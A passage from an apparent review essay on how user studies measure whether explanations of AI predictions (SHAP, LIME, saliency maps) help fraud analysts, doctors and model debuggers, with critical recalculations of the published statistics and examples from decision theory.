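95% margin = 1.96 × √(0.597 × 0.403 / 300 + 0.510 × 0.490 / 200) ≈ 0.09

The true effect of SHAP could therefore be anything from about zero to a gain of nearly 18 points.

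The comparison also has a small flaw, because the share of fraudulent payments differed between conditions. The percentages in the table imply that 92 of the 200 payments without a score were fraudulent, compared with 104 of the 196 with a score. The analysts accepted at least three quarters of payments in every condition, so they looked less accurate on a sample that contained more fraud. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to fraudulent and good payments, removes this effect. It was 60.1% for payment details only, 52.7% with the score and 59.5% with SHAP. The apparent harm from the score shrinks from 11.0 points to 7.3, and SHAP's lead over the score to 6.8.

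The analysts' opinions of the three methods did not match their accuracy with them. They rated TreeInterpreter most positively but were least accurate with it. They rated LIME worst for helping them decide quickly, perhaps because its explanations were repetitive. Those explanations used only 34 of the 111 available features, and one feature appeared in about 90% of them. Yet the analysts' accuracy with LIME was within about a point of their accuracy with SHAP.

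### What the second experiment changed

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, thought that the first experiment differed too much from the analysts' real work. They brought the same analysts back to review payments that were new to them, and made six main changes:

- About 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the real queue.
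- Analysts could escalate a payment to a senior colleague instead of accepting or rejecting it.
- Each condition had 500 payments.
- Two new conditions used placebo explanations. One listed random features, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the customer's internet address.
- Analysts answered the same questions about their confidence and the available information in every condition, and gave interviews afterwards.
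- The main measure of success was money instead of accuracy.

### Counting mistakes in dollars

Accuracy treats a mistake on a $20 payment like a mistake on a $2,000 payment, and a blocked customer like a successful thief. Amarasinghe and colleagues replaced it with percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose:

regret = [(β + δλ) × value of good payments blocked + α × value of frauds missed] / [(1 + λ) × value of all good payments]

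Here λ is the expected value of the customer's future business, as a multiple of the current payment. The researchers set it to 3, so accepting a good $100 payment is worth $400 in total. A blocked customer may pay some other way, so β, the chance of losing the sale, is 0.5. The chance of losing the customer's future business, δ, is 0.1. Blocking a good payment therefore costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times its value. Missing a fraud costs α = 3 times its value, which covers the refund, the lost goods, the fees and the risk of attracting more thieves.

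Suppose analysts review 100 payments of $100 each, and 15 are fraudulent. The possible revenue is 85 × $400 = $34,000.

| | Good payments blocked | Frauds missed | Accuracy | Loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious analyst | 15 | 7 | 78% | $1,200 + $2,100 = $3,300 | 9.7% |
| Lenient analyst | 7 | 10 | 83% | $560 + $3,000 = $3,560 | 10.5% |
| Accepting everything | 0 | 15 | 85% | $4,500 | 13.2% |

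The lenient analyst is more accurate but loses more money. Accepting everything is the most accurate policy but loses the most money. Its 85% accuracy is higher than the analysts achieved in any condition of the second experiment, so a retailer that looked only at accuracy would conclude that it didn't need analysts.

The paper gives α as −3, which can't be right for the formula as written, because every missed fraud would then reduce regret and accepting every payment would score −13.2%. The minus sign makes sense if α is the revenue from a missed fraud, which is negative. Regret subtracts actual revenue from possible revenue, so the −3 becomes a cost of +3. The published results fit +3, so the mistake seems to be in the notation rather than the results. If all payments were the same size, the error rates of analysts who saw only the score would give a regret of 9.1%, close to the reported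 8.9%.

The weights are debatable. The researchers chose them after the experiment, using data and the analysts' advice. If missing a fraud cost less than about 2.1 times its value, the lenient analyst would score higher. Amarasinghe and colleagues tried other weights and report that their findings were stable.

They also assumed that senior colleagues always decide correctly but take an extra ten minutes. An analyst who escalated every payment would therefore have zero regret but take over ten minutes on each, so regret is not very informative without the time taken.

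### Slower and more confident, but no better

| What analysts saw | Regret | Correct | Frauds caught | Good payments blocked | Escalated | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 s |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 s |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 s |
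| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 s |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 s |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 s |

The score made analysts faster and more accurate, but it didn't clearly reduce regret. With the score, they blocked fewer good payments but caught about the same share of frauds, and most of the regret comes from missed frauds.

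Adding explanations to the score made no significant difference to regret, accuracy or escalations. SHAP slowed analysts by about 16 seconds per payment and TreeInterpreter by about 14, and both differences were significant. Analysts also became more confident, saying they were sure of 12% of their decisions with payment details only, 24% with the score, and at least 34% with the score and genuine explanations.

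Placebo explanations didn't produce this extra confidence. Analysts also rated the available information much worse with placebos than with no explanation, although they had the same payment details and score in both cases. Unlike participants in some earlier placebo studies, they evidently noticed that the explanations were empty. They decided about as well with placebos as with genuine explanations, so the content that made them more confident didn't noticeably improve their decisions.

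The times appear to include the ten-minute penalty for each escalation. Analysts escalated 3.2% of payments with SHAP, so the penalty accounts for about 19 seconds of the average time and leaves 48 seconds of the analyst's own. The same calculation for the score alone leaves 38 seconds. SHAP therefore added about 10 seconds of analysts' own time, and the other 6 seconds of the difference came from five extra escalations in 500 payments. By this calculation, random features added 11 seconds and irrelevant ones 14, so much of the delay may come from having anything extra to read.

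Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that explanations made outcomes worse for the business because they added time without improving decisions. This conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports. At $36 an hour, a 16-second delay costs 16 cents. For $100 payments like those in the worked example, one percentage point of regret is worth $3.40 per payment, so an explanation that reduced regret by a twentieth of a point would cover that cost.

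The experiment couldn't detect an improvement anywhere near that small. With only about 75 frauds in each condition, the margin of error for the difference in regret between two conditions would have been about two percentage points even if every payment had been the same size. Real payments vary in size, which widens the margin. For example, LIME had the highest accuracy but also the highest regret. With equal payments, its error rates would give a regret of 9.7% instead of 11.6%, so the analysts using it probably happened to make mistakes on some unusually large payments.

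The results still give the retailer no reason to add these explanations. Average regret was higher with all three than with the score alone. Analysts also caught around 40% of frauds instead of 49%, though that drop could be due to chance.

### How far do the two studies conflict?

Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their conclusion as drastically different from that of Jesus and colleagues, who they say attributed a "statistically significant accuracy increase" to explanations. But a table in the earlier paper shows no significant difference between any explanation method and the score alone.

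The two estimates for SHAP are also compatible. Accuracy with SHAP was 8.7 points higher than with the score alone in the first experiment, with a margin of error of about 9 points, and 0.3 points lower in the second, with a margin of about 5. These estimates differ by 9 points, with a margin of about 10, so SHAP could have had the same effect both times, such as a gain of three points.

The experiments conflict more clearly about the score. Showing it lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first experiment and raised it by almost 6 in the second. Part of the reason could be the base rate, which is the share of payments that are fraudulent. Overall accuracy depends on it:

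accuracy = base rate × share of frauds caught + (1 − base rate) × share of good payments accepted

This formula converts the first experiment's results to any base rate, assuming analysts would still catch the same share of frauds and accept the same share of good payments.

| What analysts saw | First experiment at 50% fraud | First experiment converted to 15% | Second experiment at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
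| Payment details only | 60.1% | 77.0% | 76.6% |
| Details and score | 52.7% | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| With SHAP | 59.5% | 79.5% | 81.9% |
| With LIME | 58.5% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.4% | 78.1% | 80.9% |

The conversion reverses one of the first paper's main findings. Analysts were most accurate with payment details only when the fraud rate was 50%, but at 15% they would have been more accurate with any of the explanations. This is because they blocked fewer good payments when they had an explanation, and good payments are much more common in the real queue.

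The assumption behind the conversion may be wrong, since people might become more suspicious if they notice so much fraud. But these analysts accepted at least three quarters of the payments even when half were fraudulent, so they may have kept their normal work habits.

After the conversion, the two studies' results differ by at most three percentage points in four of the five conditions, but by ten in the score-only condition. The first experiment's case for explanations therefore depends on unusually poor decisions in that condition, which was the baseline for comparison. The score-only condition had about 200 decisions and was the only one in which analysts agreed with each other no more than chance would predict.

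The ten-point difference is larger than chance would usually produce, although it is the most extreme of five comparisons. Neither experiment can show what caused it. The payments may have been unusually hard, or the analysts may have performed worse than usual for a few days. The second experiment had more than twice as many payments in this condition and a realistic base rate, so its result deserves more weight.

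### Three analysts, hundreds of payments

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the smallest effect a study can reliably detect is about 2.8 times the standard error. Between accuracy with one explanation method and accuracy with the score alone, the smallest detectable difference was about 13 percentage points in the first experiment and 7 in the second. Reliably detecting a gain of two points would take about 5,800 payments per condition.

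Jesus and colleagues did plan for statistical power, though only to detect a difference of 15 points. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) found no reported power analysis in 111 of 126 quantitative user studies.

These calculations count payments as if each came from a different person. In fact three people made all the decisions, and an explanation that helps one analyst may distract another. If everyone works under both conditions, the standard error of the average effect is roughly:

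standard error = √[s² / N + 2p(1 − p) / (N × k)]

N is the number of people, k is the number of cases each person reviews per condition, p is their typical accuracy, and s is the standard deviation of the explanation's effect across people. Suppose p is 0.82 and s is five percentage points.

| People | Cases each, per condition | Total cases per condition | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 167 | 501 | 3.8 points |
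| 3 | 1,670 | 5,010 | 3.0 points |
| 30 | 17 | 510 | 2.6 points |

Collecting ten times as many cases from the same three people helps less than spreading the original number of cases over thirty people, because more cases can't reduce the first term in the formula, which reflects differences between people. *Power Contours* (Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues, 2020) examines this trade-off in psychology and neuroscience experiments and finds that the number of cases per person matters most when a person's results vary a lot from case to case compared with the differences between people.

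Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, argue that an experiment with few participants and many measurements of each can be powerful and easy to replicate, because each person serves as a separate replication. On this view, the most useful result would be a separate estimate for each of the three analysts. If SHAP slowed all three by a similar amount, that would be much better evidence than an average slowdown that one very slow analyst could have produced.

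Amarasinghe and colleagues used a regression to account for some analysts being generally slower than others. It gave nearly the same results, a slowdown of 15.9 seconds for SHAP and 14.2 seconds for TreeInterpreter. These are averages, so they don't show whether explanations slowed every analyst.

Both experiments used the same three analysts, so the second is no stronger than the first as evidence about other analysts. The retailer's managers don't need to generalise to a wider population, because these three were all the analysts available for this work there. A bank would need to generalise if it wanted to apply the result to fifty analysts of its own.

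### The order of the conditions

Both experiments also ran their stages in a fixed order: payment details only, then the score, then explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues assigned payments to conditions at random, so the payments were comparable across conditions. But analysts had more practice by the later stages, and may also have been more tired or bored.

Analysts in both experiments always worked without the score first, so practice could explain some of the time the score seemed to save. The slowdown with explanations came later, when practice should have made people faster, so practice can't easily explain it, though fatigue could.

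Confidence also rose as the second experiment went on, perhaps partly because participants grew more familiar with the task. But it fell with the placebo explanations, which came last, so familiarity isn't the whole reason.

The order also makes it harder to compare genuine explanations with placebos. Analysts escalated significantly more payments with SHAP than with random features. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that SHAP was the first explanation method the analysts saw, and that by the time they saw the placebos, they may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations. The times don't fit that account very well, because without the escalation penalty, analysts took at least as long with the placebos as with SHAP.

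Researchers can avoid most of these problems by varying the order of the conditions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues randomised the conditions in their study of Shapley values, and found that people became much faster as they reviewed more cases. But if the conditions are shuffled from one payment to the next, an analyst who learns from one explanation that a certain feature matters may look for it in the next payment, which has no explanation. This would hide some of the explanations' benefit. A reasonable compromise is to keep the same condition for a block of perhaps fifty payments and give each analyst the blocks in a different order.

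### Who takes part, and what they stand to lose

These experiments had so few participants mainly because they used professionals. Researchers can recruit hundreds of people online in a day, but those recruits don't know what a suspicious payment looks like and have no habits from the job. They are better suited to everyday tasks. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 comparative studies of AI systems from 2015 to 2019, most of which involved explanations. Many of the studies concerned recommendations or social media feeds, where mistakes do little harm and no expertise is needed.

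Professionals can also tell researchers what is wrong with an explanation. In interviews after the second experiment, the analysts asked to see how the highlighted features had related to past decisions. They also suggested using the explanations to rearrange the screen so the relevant details would be easy to find. An online volunteer would have been unlikely to suggest either idea, since both are specific to the analysts' work.

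Experts may behave differently in an experiment than at work because their incentives may be different. The analysts were judging payments from 2019, so a mistake couldn't lose the retailer a customer or let a thief escape. They also told the researchers that in their normal job they learn from continual feedback, which the experiment didn't provide. The second experiment used more realistic payments, but the analysts' decisions still had no real consequences. If mistakes mattered more, analysts might check explanations more carefully, or they might ignore them and escalate more payments.

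Studies with online workers usually use money as the incentive. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which such workers made decisions with the help of AI. Of these, 52 mentioned a bonus, usually for good performance, and 8 did not mention payment at all. Only 12 discussed how incentives might have affected the results. The few experiments that varied incentives reached mixed conclusions. One found that rewards affected overreliance, while another found that the amount at stake had no effect on how much people trusted a model.

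These bonuses are most often based on accuracy, which would be a poor choice for fraud detection. With 15% of payments fraudulent, a participant paid for each correct answer could earn 85% of the maximum by accepting every payment without reading it or its explanation. A bonus based on dollar regret would give participants a reason to look for the expensive frauds, as the retailer would want.

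## When a study finds no benefit, was there any to find?

The fraud experiments were too small to detect a modest benefit. But even a very large experiment will find nothing if no explanation could have made people much better at the task. Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose checking for this before recruiting anyone. They use decision theory, the mathematical study of choosing under uncertainty, to calculate how much an explanation could improve performance on a task.

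### The best possible score

Researchers first have to define the decision by listing the possible states of the world, the actions a person can take and the payoff for each action in each state. They also need to know what information the person has and how often it occurs with each state.

One of Hullman and colleagues' examples is a doctor who decides whether a patient needs a biopsy. Suppose 30% of patients have the disease. A biopsy pays 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not, while no biopsy pays 0.5 either way. The method compares two scores:

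best score without case information = the highest average payoff from treating everyone the same

best score with case information = the average payoff from choosing the best action for each case

Without any information about individual patients, a doctor who biopsies everyone averages 0.30 and one who biopsies nobody averages 0.50, so the best score is 0.50. Now suppose that a sign on a scan appears in 40% of patients, and that 65% of those patients are ill. Only about 7% of the others are, so the doctor should biopsy the patients with the sign and nobody else:

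0.40 × 0.65 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.56

In the long run, a doctor with only this sign to go on can't average more than 0.56, however good the explanation.

### Three values of an explanation

Hullman and colleagues write R() for the best average score that an ideal reasoner could get from the information in the brackets, X for the case information, and H for the decisions people make without the explanation.

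theoretical value = R(X) − R(nothing)

human-complementary value = R(H and X) − R(H)

The behavioural value is what a controlled user study already measures, the difference that the explanation makes to people's average score.

The theoretical value here is 0.56 − 0.50 = 0.06. Suppose doctors overlook the sign in a random third of the patients who have it, and biopsy the other two thirds. They score 0.54, and an ideal reasoner who saw only their decisions couldn't improve on that. The human-complementary value is therefore 0.56 − 0.54 = 0.02, the most any explanation could add.

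A trial with 200 patients in each group would have a margin of error of nearly 0.06, about three times the largest possible benefit, so finding no benefit would be almost no evidence against the explanation.

The human-complementary value can also understate how much doctors could gain, because R(H) is the score an ideal reasoner would get from seeing only their decisions, which can be higher than their own. Suppose the doctors biopsy everyone with the sign and half of everyone else, and score 0.43. An ideal reasoner who saw only these decisions would work out that just 40% of the biopsied patients were ill, biopsy nobody and score 0.50. The human-complementary value is 0.06, but these doctors could gain 0.13. Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that when people start below the no-information score, the behavioural value can exceed the theoretical one. In this case, a rule against biopsies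 would raise the doctors' score by 0.07 without any explanation.

Hullman and colleagues estimated the first two values for house prices. An ideal reasoner who knew a house's age, number of bedrooms and building material had an average error 24.2 percentage points lower than one who knew only the general spread of prices. For a reasoner who already had people's guesses, the same facts lowered the error by only 9 points. People had evidently used much of the information in their guesses but left plenty of it unused.

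An even simpler check is possible when people can see the model's prediction. They could always copy it, so their best possible performance is at least as good as the model's. The Siemens factory workers who saw only the AI's score did seven points worse than the AI, so they had at least that much to gain. On the beer reviews, people with the AI's answer already beat the AI, so this check can't show whether an explanation could have helped them further.

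### Why an ideal reasoner learns nothing from an explanation

Hullman and colleagues' Proposition 1 is that an explanation is worth nothing to an ideal reasoner who already has the model's inputs and its prediction:

R(inputs, prediction and explanation) = R(inputs and prediction)

The proof works because methods like SHAP calculate the explanation from the inputs and the prediction. An ideal reasoner could do the same calculation, so it can score just as well without being given the explanation. A reasoner who has the explanation can also ignore it, so having it can't lower the best score. The best possible score is therefore the same with or without the explanation. LIME's altered copies are partly random, but the randomness has nothing to do with whether the patient is ill, so it doesn't help either.

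Hullman writes in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability* that the task, not the explanation method, sets the upper limit on an explanation's benefit. If the task leaves almost nothing to gain, replacing LIME with SHAP won't help.

It also follows that explanations can help only people who don't fully use the information in front of them. That includes nearly everyone, since only an ideal reasoner has unlimited time and knows how often the model is wrong on every kind of case. A fraud analyst with a minute per payment can't weigh a hundred features, so pointing out the two that matter could help even if both were already on the screen. A developer may not know that a model relies on the patient's ID number until an explanation shows it.

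The proposition no longer applies if people can't see all of the model's inputs. If the analyst's screen doesn't show how many cards a customer has tried, an explanation that mentions four cards gives even an ideal reasoner new information. Adding the number of cards to the screen would also provide that information, so a fair experiment would show the control group the same facts without the explanation.

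People may also know things that the model doesn't. A doctor who has examined the patient may score more than 0.56, so the calculated limit would be too low. The explanation still contains nothing new, but it could help the doctor combine their own knowledge with the model's prediction. For example, an analyst who knows that a customer is travelling can discount a high score from the model if the explanation attributes it to a foreign address. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) therefore focuses on the joint value of the person's and the AI's information, rather than the value of the AI's prediction alone.

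### What people need to know already

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) prove in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that once people can see a model's prediction, an explanation derived only from the model can't help them judge whether the prediction is right, unless they already know something about the task. The paper's example is an alien who sorts texts by topic but understands no human language. If an explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of characters with sport, but can't tell whether that association is correct.

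People can use what they know to judge whether a feature should affect a prediction, and in which direction. This knowledge can also mislead them. In one dataset, the word "Chicago" helped distinguish fake hotel reviews from real ones, though most people would think it irrelevant. It helped because the fake reviews were about Chicago hotels and their writers tended not to mention specific streets or neighbourhoods.

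Chen, Feng and colleagues tested the role of such knowledge on 242 people, who judged from age and education whether someone earned over $50,000. The researchers invented the predictions and explanations. People agreed with 71% of the predictions when the two facts were labelled only "feature A" and "feature B", compared with 54% when they saw the real names. The size of this gap partly reflects the choice of predictions, half of which most people would find surprising, such as a low income for someone with a master's degree. Anyone who relied entirely on their own expectations would have agreed about half the time.

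The results for the 70 people who thought that education mattered more than age, and that both raised income, are more informative:

| Prediction | Explanation highlighted education | Explanation highlighted age |
|---|---|---|
| As they would expect | 91% agreed | 84% agreed |
| Opposite to what they would expect | 22% agreed | 25% agreed |

When the prediction matched their expectations, people were more likely to accept it if the explanation matched them too, and the difference was statistically significant. But the prediction itself affected acceptance far more than the explanation did. The experiment had no correct answers, so it can't show whether people's intuitions led them to better decisions.

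Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) measured accuracy in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 26 people to think aloud while they predicted incomes or guessed professions from short biographies. Each person saw LIME explanations for half the cases. For the other half, they saw two similar past cases, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

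| | Incomes | Professions |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| AI's prediction with LIME | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| AI's prediction with similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |
| AI alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |

Similar cases may have helped because they came with the correct answers, which LIME doesn't provide. If the AI had been wrong about both similar cases, people were quick to doubt it on the new one. With LIME, people often deferred to the AI when they had no strong opinion, and one participant complained that the highlighted words made them "think less".

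This is a plausible account of how people use explanations, but it is weak evidence of how much explanations help. Only 13 people did each task, and nobody saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. The researchers also chose cases so that the AI was wrong more often than usual, which made reasons to doubt it more useful.

### Estimates for real tasks

Hullman and colleagues applied their method to a public collection of chest X-rays. The task was to decide whether to biopsy patients who might have heart problems, with blood tests as the true answer. The theoretical value was about 0.12, roughly 25% of the score without the X-rays, so an explanation could in principle help quite a lot. It is harder to estimate how much of this doctors would already achieve, because no doctor had made the decision and the researchers had to infer it by applying a rule to radiologists' written reports.

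They also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews. Even highlighting random words improved people's accuracy by seven percentage points. The choice of words contained no information about whether a review was fake, so the highlighting must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making people more willing to accept the AI's answer. A positive behavioural value therefore doesn't show that people learned anything from the content of an explanation.

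Another demonstration came from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain models by their internal workings. The researchers trained one language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. An auditor, the language model Qwen3-14B, saw a prompt and one model's response, and had to decide whether the toxic model had written it. In some cases, the auditor also saw descriptions of up to five patterns in the model's internal activity, which the researchers had found with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. The descriptions improved accuracy by between 0.00 and 0.04. Qwen3-14B both wrote the descriptions and used them, so the result isn't direct evidence about people.

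In other tasks, people leave much of the available information unused. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, analysed an earlier experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information. People's judgements contained about 15% without the AI's predictions and only about 30% with them.

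Guo and colleagues then designed an explanation to point out what people were missing. In their experiment, 421 people estimated house prices from six facts, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. The researchers disguised two of the facts as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that an AI trained on all six could add to what people knew. Some people saw no explanation, some saw SHAP values, and some saw SHAP values with highlights on the facts that gave the AI information missing from typical human guesses.

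The AI's help reduced people's average error by 5.96 percentage points without an explanation, 5.88 with SHAP, and 6.94 with SHAP and the highlighting. Ordinary SHAP values added nothing, although there was room for improvement. The highlighting added about one point, in a task the researchers had built to suit it.

They also tested an equally accurate AI that used only the four undisguised facts, and so had less to add. Here the reduction was 5.31 points with the highlighting, compared with an average of 5.96 across all three conditions. So the highlighting seems to have been worse than the alternatives when the AI had less to add.

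### What if nobody knows the payoffs?

The most common objection to this approach is that real decisions rarely come with agreed payoffs. In the biopsy example, the value of the sign depends heavily on the payoff for not doing a biopsy:

| Payoff for no biopsy | Best score without the sign | Best score with the sign | Theoretical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
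| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

In the first row, the doctor should biopsy everyone, and in the last row nobody, so the sign makes no difference. The last row is plausible, since its payoffs are equivalent to those in an earlier version of Hullman and colleagues' own biopsy example. With those payoffs, a doctor should do a biopsy only if the patient is at least 90% likely to be ill.

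Jessica Hullman (2025), in *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, replies that anyone who calls a decision good or bad is already assuming some payoffs, and might as well state them. Researchers who are unsure of the payoffs can try several. This is a good answer if the conclusion holds for all plausible payoffs. If doctors agree that the payoff for no biopsy is between 0.30 and 0.50, the sign is worth at least 0.06. Hullman and colleagues also suggest finding the lowest value across all possible payoffs, but that is always zero, because some payoffs make the same action best for everyone.

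Participants need to know the payoffs too. If researchers score participants by a rule that wasn't disclosed to them, sensible decisions can look like mistakes. In *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making*, Jessica Hullman (2024) argues that many experiments that rank explanation methods define the decision too loosely to be informative. The house-price experiment, which Hullman co-wrote, has a mild version of this problem. Participants' bonuses depended on their squared error in dollars, so they had reason to take the most care with expensive houses. But the main results use percentage error, which counts a 10% mistake the same for any house.

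### Why the estimated limit can be wrong

The best possible score is also hard to estimate when cases are complicated. Every chest X-ray is different, so a reasoner who memorized the right answer for each one would appear perfect but know nothing about the next patient. Hullman and colleagues therefore group similar cases and check the estimate against data they set aside. In the X-ray task, they accepted a gap of up to 0.01 between the estimates from the two sets of data. That would be a small error when the value is 0.12, but a serious one when only 0.02 is left to gain.

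Grouping also discards information. If two X-rays in the same group differ in a way a radiologist would notice, the radiologist could exceed the estimated limit. Hullman and colleagues recommend showing people the grouped information in the experiment too, but a doctor who sees a blend of similar X-rays is no longer doing the real job. A low estimate is a good reason to look for a better task, but it doesn't prove that nobody could benefit from an explanation.

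### Explanations that serve other purposes

Some reasons for giving explanations have little to do with improving performance. In the comments on Jessica Hullman's *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, one reader argues that using a black box to make a decision about a person is at least slightly disrespectful, and that an explanation might make it less so. Another points out that a radiologist who is responsible for mistakes may refuse to use even an accurate system if they can't review its reasoning.

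Decision theory can handle some of these aims. A rejected loan applicant has to decide whether to appeal or what to change before applying again, and researchers can measure whether an explanation improves those choices. But many people would say the applicant deserves a true reason even if no appeal could succeed and there is nothing they can change.

An explanation can also change what someone wants. The first reader imagines an AI that correctly advises a student not to study physics, because she would probably regret it. If the explanation is that the department mistreats women, she might enrol out of indignation. The explanation has then made her decision worse by the original measure, expected regret, but she may reasonably care more about challenging the department. Hullman agrees that a fuller account should cover cases where researchers have defined the decision wrongly, which the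 paper leaves to future work.

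## Do explanations help people find faults in a model?

Developers, auditors and managers who decide whether to deploy a model have to judge the model as a whole rather than a single payment or patient. Judging the model may be the most common use of explanations, since most of the explanations described in Bhatt and colleagues' interviews were for engineers who were debugging.

Whether explanations help people find faults is hard to test, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults. Researchers therefore plant a fault, give the model to some people with explanations and to others without, and see who finds it.

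### Planting a fault and scoring the search

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) sort faults by where they arise. The training data may contain wrong labels or a spurious cue, a detail that happens to accompany the right answer but is irrelevant to the task. A coding mistake may reset some of the model's weights. Users may also give the model inputs unlike its training data.

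The researchers planted a spurious cue by putting every bird in the training pictures against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. They then showed the model empty skies and empty forests, and it classified 97% of them as the matching animal, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds.

A good test includes sound models as well as faulty ones, and needs at least two scores:

detection rate = faulty models that people flag / all faulty models

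false alarm rate = sound models that people flag / all sound models

In this invented example, a developer reviews ten faulty models and ten sound ones.

| | Faulty models flagged | Sound models flagged | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 13 of 20 |
| Explanation A | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 13 of 20 |
| Explanation B | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 16 of 20 |

Both explanations raise the detection rate to 70%, but A does so only by making the developer more suspicious of every model. If five models in a hundred were faulty, a developer using A would catch three or four of them and raise 38 false alarms. That might still be worthwhile if a missed fault could kill someone and a false alarm wastes an afternoon. A fair comparison also gives everyone the same amount of time or reports how long each search took.

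### Wrong answers give many faults away

Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw pictures of dogs with the model's predicted breeds and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The table gives median ratings for three kinds of map.

| Model | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
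|---|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, mainly because they could see that it named the wrong breeds. They rejected a model with reset weights and a model that faced unfamiliar breeds for the same reason. The maps could hardly have helped people detect the wrong labels. In a separate check, a training picture's map looked much the same whether its label was right or wrong, with a similarity between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical.

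The background fault is a better test of explanations, because a model can rely on the background and still get most answers right. Ratings varied more for this fault, and some people still recommended the model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants failed to identify faulty models from the maps. That seems a little harsh for this fault, since the median rating fell by two points with two of the three methods, and most people said the map hadn't highlighted what they expected. But the study had no comparison group that saw only the predictions, so we can't tell how much of the fall was due to the maps.

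### A cue that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) included that comparison group in a follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who receives a model for diagnosing arthritis from knee X-rays. The model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image, but the engineer has no reason to suspect this.

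They planted three cues: a tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. For example, they pasted the tag onto every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty, then trained a model to estimate bone age. To confirm that a model relied on a cue, they calculated:

spurious score = share of images from other classes that the model moves into the cue's class when the cue is added

They counted a model as faulty above 0.85 and as sound below 0.10 for every cue. Then they measured how similar various saliency maps were. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

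| Maps compared | Better if | Plain gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag | High | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Sound model on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag | Low | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound models on tagged images | Low | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Faulty and sound models on untagged images | Low | 0.37 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it, so an engineer who saw it highlighted would have learned very little about whether the model was faulty. On dog pictures, plain gradients highlighted the tag slightly more for the sound model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71).

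The last row represents an engineer who happens to look only at images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps wouldn't alert anyone. This is probably right, because the engineer has no sound model to compare with, and no map of an untagged image can highlight a tag that isn't there. The similarity scores support the conclusion less well, because 0.37 is weak similarity by the researchers' own rule of thumb, so the maps from plain gradients did differ from a sound model's. The blur was even harder to detect, and none of the maps reliably revealed it even when the researchers knew to look for it.

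*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation detect unsuspected cues, and reaches the more optimistic conclusion that some types may be effective.

The accompanying user study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. They rated dog classifiers on the same kind of five-point scale, and a random half received a warning about possible spurious cues. Besides SmoothGrad, the study tested TCAV and influence functions. TCAV estimates how much a model's output depends on a concept the user specifies, such as stripes. Influence functions find the training examples that most affected a prediction.

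| Median rating | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

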